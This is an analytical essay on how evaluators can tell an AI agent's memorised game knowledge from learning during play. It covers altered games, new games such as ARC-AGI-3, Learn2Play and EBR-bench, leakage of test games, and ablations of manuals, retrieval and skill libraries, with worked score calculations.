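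Suppose an agent finishes 60% of levels in the original game and 35% after the change, and the solver goes from 80% to 70%. The agent lost 25 points and the solver lost 10. The solver had no knowledge to lose, so its 10 points estimate how much harder the game became. That leaves

(60 − 35) − (80 − 70) = 15

points that the evaluator can attribute to the agent's knowledge no longer being true.

As with the old and new tasks, this assumes that the added difficulty alone would lower both scores by the same number of points. That is doubtful here because the scores start at different levels and different things may be hard for the two systems. For example, a search program may easily handle a longer chain of steps that causes a language model to make mistakes.

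Repeating the calculation on other scales shows how much the assumption matters. The solver kept 70/80, or 87.5%, of its score. If added difficulty shrinks every score by the same proportion, difficulty alone would have lowered the agent's score to 52.5, leaving 17.5 points for knowledge. Added difficulty might instead multiply the odds of finishing a level by the same factor for both the solver and the agent. The solver's odds fell from 4 to 2.33, a factor of 0.58. The same factor would lower the agent's odds from 1.5 to 0.875, a score of about 47, leaving about 12 points for knowledge. The estimate for knowledge therefore ranges from about 12 to 18 points, before allowing for chance.

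The estimate combines four measured scores, so chance affects it a good deal. With 100 levels per score, the standard error of the 15-point estimate is about 9 points, so the true value could easily be near zero. With 400 levels per score, the standard error is about 4.6 points.

Choosing the solver is harder in games with hidden information. A search program that reads NetHack's code would know where the monsters are, so it would be a poor stand-in for an agent that has to explore. An evaluator could train a program from scratch on each version, as Dubey and colleagues did, but the program's design can still contain assumptions. Human newcomers are another option, but they would bring general knowledge that the altered rules might contradict.

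The 15 points still mix knowledge that no longer helps with beliefs that now do harm. To separate them, the evaluator can combine the two interventions and run the agent on four versions of the game:

| | Familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 60 | 52 |
| Altered rules | 35 | 43 |

Under the original rules, the new names lowered this imaginary agent's score by 8 points, either because it no longer recognised the game or because it found the new version harder to read. Under the altered rules, the new names raised its score by 8 points. They also hid everything the agent remembered that was still true, so the false beliefs prompted by the familiar names must have been lowering its score by at least 8 points. That reasoning fails if the new names make the game easier to read, as the magic square seems to have done for tic-tac-toe. The solver can't detect this because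 it works from code that doesn't include the names, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test with a second set of names.

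## Testing on newly written or little-known games

A model that has read the NetHack wiki keeps most of its advantage in an altered version of the game, because most of the game is unchanged. An evaluator can remove that advantage completely by writing a new game for the test. No training data can describe the game before its release, so an agent that does well in it soon after release isn't recalling a guide.

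Using an existing game that few people have written about takes less work than designing one, but the evaluator has to judge how much a model may have read about it. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* takes this approach with an obscure board game.

When an agent does well on a famous game, the cause is uncertain because it may have remembered a walkthrough. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) has this problem, since it tested agents on 25 classic text adventures. Failures are easier to interpret. In Wishbringer, most models struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own record. Reading more about the game would not have helped them much.

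### What a model brings to a game it has never seen

A model playing a new game still uses its reading, arithmetic and coding skills, along with habits from other games of the same type. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing a newly written maze game with guards and moving patrols, in a harness that let it run code. Astra first wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. Although the game was new to it, Astra had surely read about thousands of mazes and guards.

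For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, the player breeds butterflies and has to infer the laws of inheritance, so a model that knows school genetics has an advantage. In another, the player tests an unknown machine and then predicts its output. One agent got full marks after searching for the machine's coefficients with a program and using Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, to check whether any other answer fitted.

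A new game therefore equalises only knowledge of that game. Designers can counter more general habits by writing hidden rules that contradict them, much as evaluators do when they alter a known game. In one game by Li and colleagues, players get promoted by stealing a coworker's lunch, not by working hard.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting moves against people

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, a set of 135 turn-based games made by the foundation's own studio. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. The prompt contains no rules, no controls and no goal beyond "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

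The designers tried to limit what a player needs to know to a few basic ideas that psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also keep the titles secret, because a title might reveal the goal, and identify each game by a four-character code.

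The designers judged two of their games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test compares the new games with one another, so the claim that they differ from existing video games relies more on the designers' judgment.

They also tried to keep luck out of the scores. They ran automated players that pressed random keys for up to a million steps, and required that these players win no level after the first, which is a tutorial that a random player may sometimes win. This precaution was sensible because the two leading entries in a 2025 preview competition had both tried as many actions as possible in the hope of stumbling on a win.

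Ten members of the public then played each game without instructions, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them finished it. 486 people tried 414 candidate games. The often repeated claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of its ten players solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

The score compares the agent's moves with people's. If *a* is the number of actions the agent took on a level and *h* is the number taken by the middle-ranked person among those who finished it, the level score is

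(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap that limits the reward for beating people. Later levels count for more, with the first level weighted 1, the second 2 and so on. Suppose an agent matches the human figure on level 1 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15,

or about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels.

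Squaring makes the score hard to interpret. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Judging which agent understood the game better requires the results for each level. People who never finished a level don't count towards *h*, so the human standard is a little tougher than it sounds.

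ARC Prize counts only turns that affect the game, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes without lowering its score. For people, it counts only the first run of a game, because it wants to measure how fast they learn rather than what they remember. It excluded visitors to its website from the official baseline, since some might have played anonymously before logging in.

At launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, under a rule that compared agents with the second-best of ten people. The foundation's April revision compares them with the middle-ranked person instead, and Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the revised table, at 0.50%. An easier standard should raise scores, but GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something besides the human baseline must also have changed.

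In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same set of 55 private games. That is the like-for-like figure, from a plain harness in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. (In a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns it scored 99.9%.)

With the plain harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. Its knowledge from training was the same each time, so knowledge can't explain the 45-point gap between the highest and low settings. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, though, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which is higher than at low effort.

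Li and colleagues object that performance on these games depends on vision as well as learning. The foundation has some evidence against this. A team at Duke University built a harness for three of the public games, and on a variant of one other game it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, so the model could evidently read that grid. On another game the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness, so poor perception remains a possible cause there.

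### Learn2Play Bench: does the agent improve?

Counting moves measures how fast an agent learns within one game, while Li and colleagues measure whether an agent does better on later attempts at the same game. Their games are in text, so the scores don't depend on vision.

At each turn the agent receives a description and a list of valid actions. In Poisoner, for example, it picks dishes for a king and learns about his tastes from the ones he refuses. Ten of the games are fixed, so every episode is identical. The other ten are re-shuffled, so the menus, characters or layout change between episodes but the rules stay the same.

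The agent plays 15 of the games for five episodes each and the five hardest for ten, and repeats the whole sequence in three separate trials. Li and colleagues convert each score to a percentage of a reference score, which is the proven best in 14 games and a partial bound or an estimate in the other six. The five hard games count three times as much as the rest.

They report four measures:

- Max is the best episode in each trial, averaged over the trials.
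- Mean is the average over all episodes.
- Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few, using two at each end of a five-episode game and three at each end of a ten-episode game.
- Learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the episode scores, in points per episode.

Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 in five episodes. Its max is 70 and its mean is 46. Its learning gain is (60 + 70)/2 − (20 + 30)/2, or 40 points, and its learning slope is 13 points per episode.

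The table shows some of the results. OpenCode is a coding agent with access to files and a command line. In the "full record" condition, the harness adds the complete history of earlier episodes to the prompt. In the "evolving prompt" condition, a method called EvoTest uses earlier episodes to rewrite the agent's instructions. The no-memory agent forgets everything between episodes.

| Player | Learning gain | Learning slope | Mean | Max |
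|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | +23.0 | +5.22 | 61.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | +23.8 | +5.88 | 56.1 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | +21.3 | +5.13 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | +25.2 | +6.30 | 51.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | +9.2 | +1.83 | 22.3 | 34.0 |
| Kimi K3, full record | +16.9 | +4.69 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
| Kimi K3, evolving prompt | +1.8 | +1.01 | 48.0 | 62.4 |
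| Kimi K3, no memory | +0.3 | +0.42 | 31.9 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory | −5.1 | −1.08 | 36.6 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no memory | −0.1 | +0.36 | 30.5 | 48.7 |
| Best person on each game | +21.6 | +7.33 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
| Average person | +10.4 | +2.72 | 31.2 | 43.6 |

The no-memory rows are the most useful control in the study. An agent that forgets each episode can't learn from one to the next, so its learning gain should be zero. The gain is close to zero for Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini. Opus 5 lost 5.1 points, probably by chance, since the other two models played the same games without any such decline. A learning gain of 5 points may therefore also be due to chance.

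These agents still averaged between 30% and 37% of the reference score. Some of that comes from general knowledge, some from what they worked out within an episode, and some may be points that random button presses would also earn. An evaluator would need a random player's score to measure that last part.

As with the NetHack lifetimes, a best score flatters the agent. Without memory, Kimi K3's max is still 22.8 points above its mean.

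### High scorers and fast learners

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest maximum and mean scores of the 11 models that Li and colleagues ran in OpenCode, but Qwen 3.8 Max has the largest learning gain and slope. Their learning gains differ by only 2.2 points, however, and with three trials per game the order could easily be due to chance.

Starting level also matters when comparing learning gains. If improvement is roughly steady, an agent's early average is about its mean minus half its learning gain. That puts Opus 5.5 at about 50 in its first episodes and 73 in its last, and Qwen at about 39 and 64. Qwen gained more points, but it started lower and closed about 41% of the distance to the reference score, compared with about 46% for Opus 5.5. Which agent learned better depends on whether the evaluator counts points gained or the share of the distance closed.

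Kimi K3 had the same mean score, 48.0, and nearly the same max with both memory methods. Yet the agent with the full record gained 16.9 points between its early and late episodes, while the agent with the evolving prompt gained 1.8. An evaluator who looked only at average scores would miss that one agent was still improving and the other had nearly stopped.

A large learning gain doesn't always mean good performance. GPT-5 Mini gained 9.2 points in OpenCode, but its average there was 22.3, compared with 30.5 with no memory. It apparently started so badly there that it still ended up behind despite improving. Learning gain should be reported with the mean, because a poor start can otherwise make a model look good at learning.

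The harness affects these figures too. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, so learning gain measures the model and harness together.

In GemForge, a game about fusing gems, an agent running Opus 5 stopped improving after it saw one fusion fail and wrote in its notes never to combine gems of that grade. It then repeated a plan that scored 426 points out of a possible 791. In Haunted Inn, where the player has to give each guest a room that breaks no taboo, an agent stopped improving because it planned poorly, although it had learned the rules. It listed the taboos correctly but filled the rooms one guest at a time, and had no safe room left for the last guest.

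The re-shuffled games separate learning the rules from remembering one instance. Li and colleagues compared learning slopes on a fixed instance and on changing ones. When the instance changed, Opus 5's slope fell from 4.10 to 3.51, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23. Sonnet 5 looked like the faster learner on the fixed instance, but much of what it learned didn't carry over to new ones. One GPT-5 Mini agent served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three episodes of Poisoner, even after the king had refused dishes in that position.

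#### The human players

Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game and found that the top human scored higher than any agent. The "top human" is the best player of each game, picked afterwards by score, so the result may combine up to 20 different people. The agents' scores are averages over three trials, with no such selection. The average student scored 43.6, lower than ten of the 11 models in OpenCode. The agents could also write code, which the students were not allowed to do.

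The students seemed to explore more than the agents, which all ran Opus 5. Li and colleagues measured how similar each episode's list of actions was to the previous one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top three students on each fixed game averaged 0.54, and the agents averaged 0.66. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and the agents 52 times out of 238 (22%). With so few human cases, this second gap could be chance.

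### EBR-bench: an obscure game with its rulebook

Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which the player builds a deck of cards and explores a wilderness over several days. Epoch AI uses only the first five days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. It scores the agent on 21 objectives within those days, including missions, rewards and certain notable events, which the agent has to discover for itself.

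Unlike the other two tests, this one gives the agent the rulebook, along with a map and a tool for looking up cards. The agent still has to discover good strategy, which few people have written down.

One run consists of ten playthroughs, and its score is the better of the last two. Epoch AI tells the agent that only those two count, so it can use the first eight to practise. Ten playthroughs produce far more text than a model can hold, so whenever the total reaches 250,000 tokens, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step Epoch AI calls compaction. The agent can also keep notes in files, which compaction does not affect.

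Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Neither the agents' scores nor their handling of fatigue improved with practice. The agents also explored very little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck's maximum score may be twice that of the weakest, but some agents used the same type in every practice game. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1.

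Flat scores could mean that the agents didn't learn, or that they learned something and then lost it. The benchmark's later version has a better control, a second kind of run in which the agent gets only two playthroughs and has to score as well as it can straight away. The learning score is the result after ten playthroughs minus the result after two.

This design has two advantages over comparing early and late episodes. Both results are the better of two attempts, so the extra tries don't inflate the difference. Both also include whatever the model already knew about card games, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The learning score may be slightly too low, because an agent can learn something from its first playthrough and use it in the second.

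In July the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI now runs each setting five times. If the standard deviation between runs were two objectives, the standard error of a learning score would be 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 objectives. A gain of five would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but a gain of two plausibly could.

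#### The answer sheet

In another condition, Epoch AI gave the agent a strategy guide. The first guide contained all the advice one experienced player could think of, and with it the agent completed between two and 3.5 more objectives. A later version, which Epoch AI calls an "answer sheet", recommends a particular deck and lists the steps to follow in the game. It had a larger effect.

An agent that does badly alone but well with the guide can carry out a good plan but failed to find one. An agent that does badly even with the guide is weak at carrying out a plan, and better notes wouldn't fix that. The first guide's small effect pointed to the second explanation, but the revised guide helped more, which suggests that the first guide was part of the problem. An agent given a list of tips still has to turn them into moves, whereas step-by-step instructions already spell out much of what to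 do.

#### Fifteen people and an outside audit

Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the makers' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early, and the rest played in a text interface on the same engine as the agents. They could finish early if they said in advance that their next two playthroughs would be the scored ones.

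The human players' experience varied, and some already knew the game, so their average isn't a newcomer's score. Their learning scores also aren't quite comparable with the agents'. A person can't forget the game and start again with two playthroughs, so Epoch AI subtracted each person's scores in the first two playthroughs from those in the last two. People may not try as hard in the early games if they know those games don't count, which would inflate the gain. Epoch AI read the human records and saw no sign of this.

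Epoch AI also paid Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine the test. The auditors praised the game but were less happy with it as a measure of learning. They thought the set-up held agents back, and that the agents' notes kept contradictions and filled up with anecdotes. They recommended forcing agents to reorganise their notes, warning them before each compaction and using one compaction method for every model. Epoch AI declined all three, arguing that keeping good notes is part of the ability being tested and that companies will use these models with their own compaction.

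On EBR-bench, changing the memory software's compaction threshold raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Those changes equal about 2.8 and 2.5 of the benchmark's 21 objectives, as much as most frontier models gain from eight practice games. A low score may therefore be due to the memory software as much as to the model.

### A winning card, removed

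GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped in September 2026. Epoch AI reports on the staff page of Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's makers, that Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid having to manage fatigue and travel efficiently, which the benchmark was meant to test. Earlier models had played the card without recognizing how powerful it was. Epoch AI banned the card, removed it from the reference materials and reran Astra and three other models.

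The card is legal in the game, and the best human player in the study had used it too. Epoch AI imposed the ban because it wants to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model finds "one weird trick".

There are good arguments for both keeping and removing the winning card. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can get better at an unfamiliar task through practice, finding the card is just what a good learner should do. Removing it after a model has won with it also looks like changing the standard for success after it has been met. But with the card in play, most of the score depends on a single discovery. Once an agent has made it, an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the agent also learned to manage fatigue, and agents that haven't made it all look much the same. One sentence in the next model's training data would also be enough to pass the discovery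 on.

The ban changes what the test measures, from whether an agent finds a way to win to whether it learns several skills together. Both are reasonable things to test, but outcome scores don't distinguish between the two, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

The ban also undermines the comparison between newer agents and the top human score, because the 15 people played in July and August, when the card was still legal. Epoch AI found that several other strong models scored about the same without the card, which suggests that older agents' results are still comparable. It plans to keep running new models both with and without the card.

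Astra may have spotted the trick by reading the cards, all of which the agents can look up, rather than by playing. Another run with only two playthroughs would help test this. If Astra uses the card just as well, its perfect scores come more from careful reading than from experience.

### How a new game stops being new

Publishing the results makes the games less novel for later models. Li and colleagues reveal the rule about the stolen lunch in their introduction, and their appendix lists what the player needs to learn in each game. Any model trained on that paper will start with an advantage. Their generator can vary some of the hidden rules, so new seeds would restore part of the difficulty, but the model's training data would still indicate what sort of rule to look for.

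ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the release of 342 step-by-step human replays of the 25 public games. The replays are valuable to researchers, but they would also let a program repeat a winning run. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on every public game. It therefore never reports scores on those games.

Training on similar games does more damage, because it can happen even if no test game leaks. The foundation believes this happened to its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles of this kind, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of these puzzles, a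 new one will usually be close to one the model has practised.

When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention the test or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's own colour code. This is strong evidence that the model had seen the test's public material, but much weaker evidence that training on such puzzles explains its score.

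The same doubt applies to the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after the public games did, which is enough time for a company to build thousands of similar games and train on them. ARC Prize regards the result as real progress towards generalization but says it isn't evidence of AGI. No one can tell from the scores alone how much of the rise comes from better general learning and how much from familiarity with this kind of game.

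#### Keeping games new

The foundation's main defence is to keep most of the games private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less. The foundation splits the private games into two sets of 55. One is for testing commercial models, which requires sending the games to their makers' servers. The other is for the official competition, and only a few partners can access it.

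Because the private games are secret, outsiders can't check that they are as novel as the foundation believes. The official leaderboard excludes harnesses made specially for the test, but no one outside a company can see what data it trained its model on.

Evaluators can measure how much a set of games has leaked through use by holding other games back. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 110 games into two sets of 55, tests every new model on one set for a year, and then tests a new model once on both. A higher score on the used set suggests that its games have leaked. If scores have a standard deviation of 35 points across games, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of 35 × √(2/55), or about 6.7 points. The test would detect a 20-point leak but miss a five-point one. It would also miss training on similar games, which raises scores on both sets.

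To catch that, the evaluator needs games of a kind that no one has published, and has to keep writing new ones. Transcripts can help in the meantime. If an agent names a game's mechanic before making any move that could reveal it, as the model that knew the colours did, it didn't learn that mechanic during the run.

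## Removing manuals, retrieval and parts of the harness

No model can have read about a game written for the test, but its harness may still include instructions for playing. Prompts often contain a manual or a list of tips, and some harnesses include programs written by experienced players. An evaluator can measure the effect of this help on any game with an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of the system and running the agent again to see how the score changes. The opposite control is the open-book condition, in which the evaluator gives every agent the full rules or manual.

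Removing part of the harness doesn't change what the model knows. For example, a model playing NetHack without the manual in its prompt can still use its own knowledge of the game, so the drop in score measures only what the manual added. A small drop may mean that the manual was useless or that the model already knew what was in it.

### Running an ablation

The evaluator first lists every part of the harness and notes whether it provides knowledge, memory or perception. Tips are easy to miss because they often appear among instructions for formatting answers. The evaluator then chooses a replacement for each part.

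| Part | What it carries | What to put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Manual in the prompt | Knowledge | A manual of the same length for a different game |
| Wiki search | Knowledge | A search tool that returns unrelated pages |
| Worked examples | Knowledge and the answer format | Examples in the same format from another game |
| Hand-written skills | Knowledge, perception and control | The ordinary game commands |
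| Full record of the run | Memory | The last few observations |
| Program that describes the screen | Perception | The raw screen |

Replacing a component is usually better than removing it, because removal also changes the length and cost of the prompt. Suppose a manual takes up 8,000 tokens, the rest of the prompt takes 4,000, and the harness sends both with every call. On a budget of 6 million tokens, the agent can make 500 calls with the manual and 1,500 without it. If the evaluator allows 500 calls either way, the agent with the manual uses three times as many tokens. An irrelevant manual of the same length keeps both calls and tokens equal, though it may distract the agent.

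The evaluator should say which tokens count, since providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In one test by Fox and colleagues, making the agent summarise its history sooner cut the input from 46.4 to 24.3 million tokens per game. The cost fell only from the equivalent of 7.1 million full-price tokens to 6.9 million, because less of the input qualified for the discount.

The evaluator then runs the complete agent and versions with one part replaced at a time, using the same model and seeds. Reading some transcripts is also worthwhile, because removing a wiki that the agent never searched will change nothing, even if the wiki contains useful information.

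### The agent that read the paper

An early example is *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), which presents an agent that reads the academic paper that introduced Crafter, a simplified Minecraft. A language model picks out the paragraphs that would help a player, answers four questions about each, such as what every action requires, and removes duplicates. The harness pastes the result into the prompt.

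At each step the agent also answers nine fixed questions, from what objects are in view to which action is best, and the harness feeds each answer into the questions that depend on it. A separate program turns the screen into text, so the model doesn't have to read images.

Crafter gives a reward of one point for each new milestone and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. Wu and colleagues changed one part at a time and averaged five trials.

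| Change to the agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 12.3 |
| Altered version of the text from the paper | 9.4 |
| Descriptions of the actions only | 8.2 |
| No text from the paper | 0.5 |
| Two questions per step | 7.3 |
| Nine questions, not linked to one another | 4.3 |
| One question per step | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 | 3.3 |

Random play earned 2.1 and human experts earned 14.3. Without knowledge from the paper, this agent did worse than random play, so that knowledge clearly helped it a lot. Descriptions of the actions recovered 7.7 of the 11.8 lost points. The descriptions probably included what each action requires, so they may have supplied recipes as well as explaining the controls.

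The text wasn't enough by itself, as the other rows show. GPT-3.5 was given the same paper and earned 3.3. When GPT-4 answered the same nine questions without the links between them, it earned 4.3, though that result varied a lot between trials.

Wu and colleagues argue that Crafter was new to GPT-4 because it came out after the model's training data ends. But Crafter borrows heavily from Minecraft. *Mars* (2024), a later paper that tests agents on altered versions of Crafter, reports that GPT-4 scored 81% on a 72-question multiple-choice quiz about the ordinary game, though this may have been a newer version of GPT-4. Still, the 0.5 shouldn't be read as the score of a model that knows nothing about the game. GPT-4 may have had useful knowledge that it failed to apply, like the NetHack agents that ate rotten food.

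The paper also limited SPRING, which never placed a stone because the paper didn't describe doing so as useful. Placing a stone is one of the easiest milestones to reach by accident.

#### Reward and score

The size of an ablation effect depends on the measure. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) compares SPRING with other GPT-4 agents on Crafter. SPRING's reward was about 19% higher than the 10.3 earned by Reflexion, an agent that reviews its own mistakes. SPRING's official Crafter score was more than twice Reflexion's, at 27.3% against 12.8%.

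The official score rewards variety. If *s* is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches a given milestone, the score is

exp(average of ln(1 + *s*) over the 22 milestones) − 1.

Suppose one agent reaches the same 10 of 22 milestones in every episode, while another reaches each of the 22 in 45.5% of episodes. Both average 10 milestones per episode, but the first gets an official score of about 7% and the second 45.5%. A manual that makes an agent try many different things will therefore look much more valuable on the official score than on reward.

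The comparison of SPRING with Reflexion is also not an ablation, because the two agents differ in many ways at once.

### Giving every agent the book

The open-book condition helps explain why one model beats another. Suppose model A scores 30 and model B scores 18 without a manual, and they score 33 and 30 with one. The manual shrinks the gap from 12 points to 3, so most of A's lead came from knowing what the manual states. If they scored 40 and 28 with the manual, the gap would still be 12 points, and A's lead would have to come from something else, such as planning or skill at using what it reads.

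GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 show the second pattern in Crafter, since a 9-point gap remained when both had the paper. There is no matching result for GPT-3.5 without the paper, so we can't tell whether the paper narrowed or widened the gap.

The manual has to be complete. *SmartPlay* (2023), a suite of games for testing language models, gives every model the text that SPRING extracted from the Crafter paper. That text leaves out the 2 pieces of wood needed for a crafting table and the 8 stones needed for a furnace. Minecraft's furnace also takes 8 blocks of stone, so a model that knows Minecraft can fill in the furnace requirement from memory, while other models have to experiment. An evaluator can look for such gaps by asking someone who has never played to finish the game using only the manual.

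A manual can also hurt performance if it describes a different game. *Mars* gave an agent knowledge of ordinary Crafter before it played altered worlds, and in one type of altered world the agent did worse than it did without that knowledge. The paper suggests that stating the usual rules made it harder for the agent to accept unusual ones.

How much a manual adds also depends on how easily a model can guess its contents. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points in the shop tasks and 22.4 in the airline tasks. One likely reason is that a model can guess most of a shop's rules, but not a particular airline's baggage fees.

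How the harness delivers a manual also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues split the airline policy, word for word, into several documents that the agent opens when it needs them. Their small model, Gemma 4 12B, scored 11.5 points lower this way than with the whole policy in the prompt, because some rules depended on rules in other documents. Two open-book tests could therefore give quite different scores.

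The main experiment compared adding rules to the documents with training the model by trial and error. On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, the success rate was 27% with the added rules and 5% with training alone. On tasks the original agent had always solved, the trained model succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, and the untrained model with the added rules 87% to 93%. The rules mostly supplied missing knowledge, while training made the agent more reliable at what it could already do. Chance affects which tasks fall into each group, since an agent may fail a task in every trial through bad luck, but this applies equally to both methods.

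### Looking things up

An agent with a wiki has to think to search it, find the right page and apply the information. Removing the wiki shows the combined effect of these steps but can't show which step fails.

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) tests agents on Minecraft crafting and has the parts needed to separate domain knowledge from planning. The agent sees the crafting screen as text or as an image and has to make a given item. Evaluators can let it search the Minecraft Wiki, or replace the search with an "oracle" retriever that always supplies the right information. A handwritten planner provides a standard for good play. Some items are impossible to make, so the agent also has to recognise when to give up.

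Dagan and colleagues report that language models did worse than the planner on these problems. As an invented example, suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks with no wiki, 38% with the search tool and 55% with the oracle, while the planner solves all of them. Search adds 8 points, and better searching could add up to 17 more. The agent fails the other 45% of tasks even with the right recipe, so those failures reflect planning, the interface or mistakes in carrying out the plan.

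*RAT* (2024) tests a method for revising a plan with retrieved text. It uses Minecraft partly because ChatGPT made up facts about the game and open-weight models knew little about it. Minecraft is therefore a sensible place to test whether a wiki helps, but the benefit may be smaller for newer models that know the game better.

The scoring also limits what retrieval can contribute. *RAT* checked plans in a text simulator that doesn't model how a player arranges materials on the crafting table. A wiki page that shows the arrangement for a wooden pickaxe would help a real player, but it can't raise the score there.

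### Voyager's library of programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) ablated six parts of Voyager, a Minecraft agent that uses GPT-4 to propose its next task, write a program for it, and check whether the program worked. Voyager saves successful programs in a library and can call them again in later tasks. The results for the library are the most useful here because Wang and colleagues tested it both inside Voyager and inside another agent.

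The library made little difference early in the agents' first world. Voyager needed 11 rounds of prompting to make stone tools with the library and 9 without it. For iron tools it needed 21 rounds with the library and 29 without it, and it made a diamond tool only with the library, in one of three runs.

The library was more useful when the agents started again in a new world with an empty inventory. Each agent had three attempts at each of four new goals: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a lava bucket and a compass. The other agent was AutoGPT, which splits a goal into smaller ones and works through them.

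| Agent | Successful attempts, of 12 | Average rounds for a golden sword |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | none succeeded |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 | 30 |
| Voyager without the library | 11 | 30 |
| Voyager | 12 | 18 |

GPT-4 wrote the library while playing, so some of its content is experience from the run. But GPT-4's training data also included text about Minecraft, and the programs are built on Mineflayer, software that already has functions for controlling a Minecraft character. The prompt also contained some knowledge. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later version that adds images, it steered the choice of tasks towards collecting resources from wood to diamond. Removing the library leaves these other sources of knowledge in place.

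Wang and colleagues also report that Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as the other agents. This shouldn't be credited to the library, because AutoGPT also lacked Voyager's methods for choosing tasks and checking its own work. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt the other agents, which came from other fields, to Minecraft.

### 78 skills for NetHack

Cupiał and colleagues raised average NetHack progression from 0.69% to 1.98% with CodeHack, a library of programs. Unlike Voyager's library, CodeHack was written by people before the agents started playing.

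This comparison is better controlled than most because only the list of available actions changed. Agents had the same observations, type of character and limit of 5,000 game steps. The agents with skills used 1.74 million tokens per episode, compared with 6.72 million for the agents with ordinary commands, so a larger token budget can't explain their gain.

Both versions also had software that stored the map, tracked the inventory and reported when an action had no effect. The 0.69% is therefore the score of a model helped by that software, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the software contributed.

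| Model | Ordinary commands | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 4.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.31 | 3.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.45 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.69 | 1.98 |

All the models received the same library, yet the gap between GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B grew from 1.78 to 4.41 points. Equal help doesn't necessarily bring agents' scores closer together, because a stronger model may use it better.

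#### Whose knowledge the skills contain

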